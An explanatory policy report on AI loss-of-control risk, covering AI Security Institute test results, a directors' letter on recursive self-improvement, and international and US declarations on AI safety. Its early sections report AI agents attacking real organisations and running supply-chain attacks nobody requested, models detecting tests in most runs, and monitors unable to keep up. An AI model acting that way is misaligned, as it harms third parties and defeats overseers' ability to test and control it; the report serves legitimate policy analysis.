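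Evidence about models' behaviour emerged by accident in July. The AI Security Institute (AISI) *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that researchers had set several models. In ten runs, or about 8%, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations that nobody had told it to target. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters, as it often does to test what a model can do. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

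AISI then tested for the same behaviour deliberately. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the institute put it through cyber evaluations in which other language models simulated everything outside the model, so nothing it did could affect a real system. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. It ran supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI had again turned off the filters that are supposed to block such activity, so the figure indicates what the model would attempt, not how often an attack would get through in public use.

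The most recent results again concern what models can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested both models on a simulated company network that had a reviewed security design and no deliberate way in. Both found a way through. Two and a half years earlier, the models AISI tested had struggled with university exercises.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

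Two officials, AI Security Institute (AISI) directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. They published it the next day at his request.

Their main conclusion, which Burnham read to a committee of MPs, was that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that they "remain highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times, they also wrote that recursive self-improvement had become a much nearer prospect over the previous few months because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. This warning is much more direct than anything in the Trends Report a year before, when AISI called loss of control hypothetical.

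The directors combined AISI's own tests with figures from companies and from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR's estimate comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table separates these sources and is based on the account of the letter in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post.

| Finding | Where it comes from |
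|---|---|
| Each OpenAI researcher directs, on average, nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of 2026 | OpenAI |
| Agents complete nearly half of OpenAI's research tasks of several hours without human help | OpenAI |
| OpenAI has for the first time rated a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement | OpenAI |
| AI leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
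| Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, using Anthropic's internal data |
| GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was in a test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this | AISI |

Every figure on the automation of research therefore comes from the companies, while AISI's own contribution is about the limits of safety methods. Besides the result on test awareness, ai-monitor reports that neither human reviewers nor AI monitors can reliably keep up with what AI agents do.

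The companies' figures are striking but need careful interpretation. OpenAI's number measures how much work the agents do, and six days of agent work may be less useful than one day of a good researcher's work if much of it goes into experiments that produce nothing useful. Anthropic's 26% depends on what the company counts as leading a piece of research. These problems weaken the evidence from the growth in both figures less, provided the companies kept the same definitions all year.

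The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that AI agents now write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. In some projects AI also proposes and tests its own ideas, though people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In recursive self-improvement, more capable AI can do more research, which can in turn produce even more capable AI.

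In the primer, AISI described two ways the loop could cause harm. Faster progress could produce abilities that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before anyone has measured them or developed protections. Also, as AI does more of the work, each generation of systems has more influence on the next.

Only the second of these becomes more serious as people drop out of the process, because the first depends only on speed. If a safety test takes three months and the pace of progress doubles, developers will advance as far during the test as they used to in six months. AISI is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go, and gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

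### Reliance on company data

METR has produced the nearest thing to an independent check on the companies' claims. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, while much of research consists of deciding which task is worth doing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which runs from a modest improvement to a pace that would leave governments very little time to respond.

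Mowshowitz also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. This is worrying, but a bottleneck might become visible only when a company reaches it.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removal and added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

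There are two reasons not to dismiss the estimate. First, METR had extensive access to internal data and was willing to disagree with the company. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Second, it is hard to say which way Anthropic would want to mislead, since it might exaggerate its progress to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation.

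Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a partial remedy: regular figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data. This would make the figures more credible, although the access would still be voluntary on Anthropic's part.

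AISI has the same problem, because it tests unreleased models only when companies provide them. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies the lack of legal powers over access as a gap in UK policy.

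### Do tests predict how models behave in use?

Tests can understate or overstate the risk a model poses. The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, and it brings in specialists to probe further. Such tests make a model look safer than it would be in a skilled attacker's hands. But AISI ran its most alarming tests of 2026 with safeguards switched off, and ordinary users would not have access to the model in that state.

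AISI's finding on test awareness is more troubling. If a model recognises a test in 85% of runs, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret, since a model might attack a target because it has realised that its surroundings are simulated and nobody will be hurt.

The July incident partly addresses that last possibility, because the agents' targets were real. But the agents were still working on a test with some filters off, and they may have treated everything they found as part of the exercise. AISI's figures are therefore best read as evidence that current models sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. Other researchers can check only part of the work, because AISI withholds some of its methods for security reasons.

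According to ai-monitor, de Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them, and may never release some. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, had already said that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and that dangers now appeared during development. A test just before release would come too late to catch those dangers.

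### How likely is loss of control?

AISI has published no probability for a loss of control, and individual estimates vary widely. AJ Bell reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a "species-ending risk" within ten years at more than 10%. His estimate is an expert judgement rather than a test result, and it concerns extinction, which is a narrower outcome than loss of control.

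Experts disagree even about the automation of AI research, the step before loss of control. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop at which specialists could not agree how far this automation would go, partly because they started from different assumptions. A year later, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who believed their companies were close to fully automating AI research, called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, examined their case and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation. It thought the resulting speed-up and the risks were less well understood, but still supported some government preparation.

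Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known case for doubting the danger in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people will hand over important decisions slowly, and only after a system has proved reliable in less important work. A system that pursued the wrong goals would usually fail at that stage. Meanwhile, organisations can limit what an AI system has permission to do, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down, as they do with other dangerous technology.

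The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Narayan told Parliament that existing good security practice would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. But they assume that good behaviour in low-stakes work is informative, which is a less safe assumption for a model that can usually detect when it is being tested. They also assume that organisations will be slow to hand over important work to AI, yet if Anthropic's figures are right, the share of its research led by AI rose from under 1% to 26% in less than a year.

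## What have governments declared together since 2023?

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments issued seven joint texts that deal at least partly with the risks of advanced AI. At the Bletchley and Seoul summits, they warned of catastrophic or severe harm and of AI systems escaping human control. They left those warnings out of the summit statements of February 2025 and February 2026, then returned to the subject of control in autumn 2026, after incidents with AI agents that summer. None of the seven texts estimates how likely the worst outcomes are or creates a legal duty, unlike the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which binds the states that ratify it.

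| Text | Words on severe harm | Words on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Only a general reference to a range of risks | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons | Models that could "evade human oversight" |
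| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | "serious risks to safety and security" | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | "cascading systemic risks" | "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control" |

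Governments were more direct about control in November 2026 than they had been three years earlier, but neither text from autumn 2026 repeated the word "catastrophic".

### Bletchley, November 2023

On the opening day of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade. China and the United States both signed, as Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) noted, but Russia did not.

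The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration said frontier AI could cause serious harm through intentional misuse or unintended problems of control. According to ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, they were particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

The countries that signed the declaration agreed that there was "potential" for catastrophic harm, but did not specify how many people it might affect or how probable it was. A government that thought loss of control very unlikely could still have signed. Silicon UK overstated the agreement when it summarised the declaration as saying that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity".

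The Bletchley Declaration gave developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for making their systems safe, including by testing them. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies based on it, which could differ between countries. The declaration set no penalty for countries that did neither. The only date it gave was for the next meeting. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a forum post that reproduces the text, mentions plans to meet again in 2024.

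Sunak praised the agreement on "the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI". This description was fair, because the signatories had promised to study the risks but had agreed on very little about how to control them. The scientific work went ahead and produced the International AI Safety Report.

### Seoul, May 2024

Governments produced two main texts at the next summit, in Seoul. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a Ministerial Statement the next day.

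The leaders' text is the vaguer of the two. It treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, and in paragraph 5 of the version published by the UK government, the leaders call for more cooperation on all three. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), an annex to the leaders' text, is more practical and supports cooperation between national AI safety institutes. According to the UK government, the UK, the United States, Japan and Singapore had all founded such institutes by then. The UK government also announced safety commitments from 16 AI companies at the same summit.

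The ministers were much more specific about the danger. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes their concern that AI could help "non-state actors" develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised a severe risk from models that might evade human oversight by bypassing safeguards, deceiving people, or copying themselves without permission.

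On this second risk, the ministers referred to a model's "capability or propensity", that is, what it can do or what it tends to do. A model may be able to deceive its operators but never try. The ministers described this problem well before they could measure it, as most of AISI's evidence about propensity came only in 2026.

In the most concrete promise of the early declarations, 27 nations and the EU agreed to work out together the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if not reduced, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. They also agreed to make their national risk management systems compatible. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said the work would take place "over the coming months". Ministers wanted proposals ready to discuss before the next summit, in France.

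That summit opened less than nine months later, and its joint statement contained no thresholds. Nobody faced consequences, because the ministers had only stated an ambition.

China did not join the Ministerial Statement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* reported. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join either. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists Mexico and New Zealand as signatories, though neither had signed at Bletchley.

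### Paris, February 2025

France called its event the AI Action Summit and gave it a broader agenda. About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Their priorities included wider access to AI, its effect on jobs, market concentration and AI's energy use.

The signatories gave safety one short passage, in which they praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", meaning the spread of false or misleading information. They did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. A lack of evidence is unlikely to explain the omission, because the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report had been out since May 2024 and the first full edition appeared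 less than two weeks before the summit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

The UK and the United States both refused to sign. A UK government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text, but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that the UK was following the American lead, and Keir Starmer's spokesman said he did not know why the United States had refused.

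The United States offered no comparable explanation of its refusal. The closest was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he said "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

By these accounts, the two governments had nearly opposite complaints. The UK thought the statement said too little about security, while Vance objected to the whole direction of European regulation. Within days, the UK government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, which lends some support to its explanation. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that Britain's decision not to sign put its credibility on safe AI at risk, although the trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the decision.

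### New Delhi, February 2026

More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit, this time including the UK, the United States and China. They called for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust" and said it was important to better understand AI's potential security aspects. They again left out catastrophic harm and loss of control, even though the second edition of the International AI Safety Report had appeared earlier that month.

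Most of the declaration concerns sharing the benefits of AI, including access to computing power, skills and scientific research. Its main safety measure is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. All the initiatives are voluntary, and none has a deadline that matters for frontier AI. This probably made the text easier for the United States to accept. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI.

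The UK's decision to sign is harder to reconcile with its position a year earlier, when it rejected the Paris statement for being unclear on governance and weak on national security. The New Delhi text was hardly stronger on either, and the government did not explain why it treated the two differently. It may have judged that staying outside a declaration with so many signatories would do more harm than good. It may also have wanted to improve relations with the host.

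### The call for human control, September 2026

On 21 September, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly, leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which is about one page long. Unlike the earlier texts, it describes events that had already happened. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

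The leaders were more careful about the future. They wrote that "leading scientists and executives" were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. This only reports a fear, but the leaders then adopted it as a reason to act: "industry, governments and society must act now". They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
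- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise.
- UN members should consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The leaders addressed the first request to companies, but a company cannot make testing mandatory for itself as a law can, because it can later change its own rules. If the leaders meant a legal requirement, governments would have to pass it, and the second request does not ask them to. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, described the leaders as calling for mandatory testing, which matches their wording but does not specify who would compel it.

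The third request goes further than anything agreed at the four summits, because none of the earlier declarations provided for verification, which means checking whether a state or company is keeping its promises. But the leaders asked only that states "explore" the idea, and they said "now" rather than setting a date.

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later Stanciuc counted 21.

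The governments with the most influence over frontier AI did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (2026) listed the United States, China, the UK, France, India, Japan and South Korea among the non-signatories, but cautioned that not signing does not amount to opposition. The caution was justified for France, which hosted its own declaration seven weeks later.

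### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some by video. The meeting produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Unlike the earlier declarations, it was signed by both governments and AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

The statement calls for particular attention to dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to the risks of "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". It does not estimate how likely any of these are.

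The full text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), has three parts. In the first, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish their evaluation findings, except for sensitive material, in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They expect to use an existing network of government testing bodies, which succeeded the network that formed after the Seoul summit.

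Second, they divide up responsibility. Policymakers recognise that the law needs to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers commit to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about, and to have ways of shutting down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use".

The mention of internal use matters because the summer's incidents happened in testing or development, whereas the September call had specified testing before deployment. A shutdown mechanism that works during training could help, but the commitment covers only operations the developer controls, so it would not apply to a stolen or downloaded copy of a model.

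Third, the signatories promise to share information about serious incidents. Policymakers also commit to providing confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, who raise reasonable concerns about systemic risks.

The signatories' promises vary in strength. They "commit" to some things but only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They "recognize the value" of reporting AI control incidents promptly, and agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which leaves open whether they need a new body to coordinate this. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with their existing arrangements, so a company that already limits what evaluators may see could continue to do so.

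The strongest promise on paper is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. Companies may already have to obey such standards in countries that have them. The promise has no effect in countries without them, and DSIT had found such a gap in the UK in 2024.

### Did the UK join either text?

The UK was not among the September call's signatories at its launch, and there is no good evidence that it has joined since. On 12 November the UK's AI minister, Narayan, signed a separate agreement with Norway, whose prime minister heads the call's list of signatories. In the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the two countries agree to explore sharing best practice on AI security, testing and evaluation, and to work towards more compatible international governance. They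 do not mention the call, and they specify that their statement creates no rights or obligations.

Official copies of the Paris Call list different signatories. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's copy, published on the morning of 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and gives 9 November as the date all nine signed.

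Press reports do not support the longer list. Stanciuc (2026) still counted six countries in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* on the evening of 10 November. Downing Street's account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), describes Burnham joining the call, thanking Macron and offering AISI's expertise, but does not mention a signature.

Two details make the Dutch list more credible than this suggests. Downing Street published its account about two hours before the French presidency posted the declaration, so the omission may mean only that the text was not yet final. Also, the French and Dutch copies include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian copy does not. Canada may have been working from an earlier draft, and it notes on its page that the list of signatories "is being updated". But the Dutch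 copy leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI, which the Canadian copy includes, so the Dutch copy is not obviously the more complete record.

The UK probably signed the Paris Call, but the only evidence is a list on another government's website. It would be odd for ministers to sign a declaration on loss of control without telling the public, given how prominently Burnham raised the subject three weeks later.

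| Text | UK | United States | China | Deadline for action on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | None, beyond meeting again in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris summit statement | Refused | Refused | Signed | None |
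| New Delhi declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
| September 2026 call | Not at launch | Not at launch | Not at launch | None |
| Paris Call | Probably signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |

China and the United States have signed the same text only twice. At Bletchley, when the subject was new, their promises were mostly about research. The New Delhi text no longer mentioned the severe risks. A text that names those risks and commits both countries to act on them would be new, and the record gives little reason to expect one soon.

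### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, has criticised the Paris statement. Stanciuc reports this criticism and also notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits, such as a dangerous ability at which a company would have to stop training or hold back a release. Ministers had agreed in Seoul to work on such limits, but the Paris signatories left this work out of their statement.

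Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, raised two further doubts: nobody had explained how anyone would enforce the commitments, and they might achieve little without the United States and China. Google and Meta had not signed either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, so the American government was at least willing to discuss the subject.

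Suppose a developer that signed the Paris Call finds one of its agents attacking outside computers during training. Under the Call, the developer should be able to shut the agent down, and it has accepted that there is value in telling governments quickly. But the Call sets no deadline for reporting, unlike the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets one of 24 hours. The Call also gives no authority the power to inspect the developer's systems. If the developer didn't report the attack, the other signatories could complain and an employee could use a whistleblower channel.

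Macron argued for the declaration that day, saying that AI was moving fast and already posed "real risks to our collective security". He said the meeting had secured commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, shared alerts after serious incidents, and responsibility for developers. The declaration adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. On this view, even a loose agreement is worth having if leading developers will sign it, because governments can use it straight away and add to it later.

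CeSIA is right to criticize the call on enforcement, but the signatories have the better argument on coverage, because the promises about shutdown and internal use are relevant to what went wrong in the summer. Whether the call has any effect will depend mostly on two other promises, the standard format for evaluation results and the public repository. Outsiders can check these most easily, but they have no deadline, so it will be hard to say when the signatories have broken them.

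The Paris Call is also easy to confuse with a French declaration on protecting children, presented at the Paris Peace Forum the same week and covered in The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The United Arab Emirates joined that declaration and had signed the September call, but it is on neither list of the Paris Call's signatories.

### The United Nations

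Only the UN includes nearly every state, and its members have so far focused on evidence and discussion. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they committed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly limited their work to non-military uses of AI and asked them for an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it.

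The International AI Safety Report comes from a similar group, but the panel covers AI's opportunities and effects as well as its dangers. The panel's formal link to the General Assembly could make its findings harder for governments to ignore, though it could also help governments block them. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

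World leaders returned to the subject in September 2026, when the Security Council also held a meeting on AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He welcomed the calls for pacing, coordination and more capacity, but thought the situation's urgency required practical solutions.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The leaders had set no deadline in either of their declarations that autumn. A week later Burnham also called for international agreement, which he wants to pursue through the G20.

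As Secretary-General, Guterres can propose a framework and bring states together, but he cannot compel them to meet the deadline. States decide whether to negotiate and whether to be bound. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so almost all of the year he asked for will pass under his successor.

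## How have the United States, China and other countries described the risk?

In 2023 the United States named AI evading human control as a security risk, but since January 2025 its government has been more concerned with keeping its lead in AI. China called for AI to stay under human control in 2023, and its later official texts describe how people might lose that control. South Korea and India also list loss of control among the risks, though neither treats it as a reason to slow down. Japan's government has worried more that the country develops and uses too little AI.

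### The American order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can have the force of law where Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power, but the next president can revoke it.

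The order opens with AI's potential for "both promise and peril". It warns that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, displace workers, weaken competition and endanger national security. Loss of control appears only later, in a definition.

Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples. The first two, helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction and enabling powerful cyberattacks, are forms of misuse. The third is permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The wording left unclear whether the model would evade control itself or help a person do so. A model met the definition even if its developer had added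 safeguards.

The definition mattered because companies developing such models had to report to the government. Biden told the Commerce Department to require the reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to disclose:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
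- who owned the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the results companies reported had to include any tests they had run of whether a model could copy itself or spread, but a company that had run no such tests had nothing to report on this.

Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Training would take longer in practice, but the government would still know about every site that could train a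 10²⁶-operation model in a matter of weeks.

These duties gave the government information but no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not adopted it when Biden left office.

Biden argued that the country could not get the full benefits of AI without reducing its "substantial risks". He also wrote that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead", so the wish to stay ahead predates his successor. But for Biden, leading included developing safeguards and promoting them abroad, even to "our competitors".

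### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A note in the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. Accounts often credit Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which Trump signed three days later. Tech Policy Press' *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes that order as revoking plans and actions under Biden's order.

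In the later order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to immediately review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's revoked order. The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The administration called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" in a later fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

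The administration published its programme, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. The plan calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, and so ranks the risk of falling behind above any danger from the technology itself.

Even so, the plan acknowledges that "novel national security risks" could soon come from the most advanced AI systems, an admission that Bullock (2025) welcomed in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* for the Institute for Law & AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, these risks include new kinds of cyberattack and help with building weapons of mass destruction. The plan assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American counterpart of AISI, to evaluate frontier models for such risks in partnership with their developers.

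The administration also acknowledged in the plan that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposed research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. It said that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan therefore treats weak control mainly as an obstacle to using AI, whereas Biden's order had treated systems evading control as a security threat.

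### The presidential texts of June 2026

Trump addressed frontier AI again on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", but almost all of its measures concern cybersecurity.

Under the order, agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release:

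1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can together choose which partners receive it early, so that they can strengthen their defences.

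The test measures only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was good at deceiving its operators but mediocre at hacking, though Biden's definition could have. Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The administration's reason was that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

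Trump came closer to addressing human control that month in a memorandum for defence and intelligence agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. An agent that hid its activity from its operators would presumably fail this requirement.

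The memorandum applies only to the government's own systems, however. It also requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its product during a conflict. But it could also slow the response to a dangerous fault, because the developer may be the first to notice one and would need the government's approval to fix it.

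Trump argued that the military should adopt AI faster because earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and competitors were using AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The memorandum presents poor oversight as a failing of America's rivals, and American military superiority as part of the answer.

### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He did not rule out smaller dangers, and his June orders had treated AI-enabled cyberattacks as a real danger.

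Three weeks later Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force's members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its main purpose is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", though Trump said it would also protect Americans' interests. The week before, he had hosted AI executives and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord.

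Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September that he and China's President Xi Jinping had agreed to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". So when Trump says the United States must lead in superintelligence, he is not necessarily predicting that anyone will build superintelligence in the usual, stricter sense.

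In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that those elements needed very careful management.

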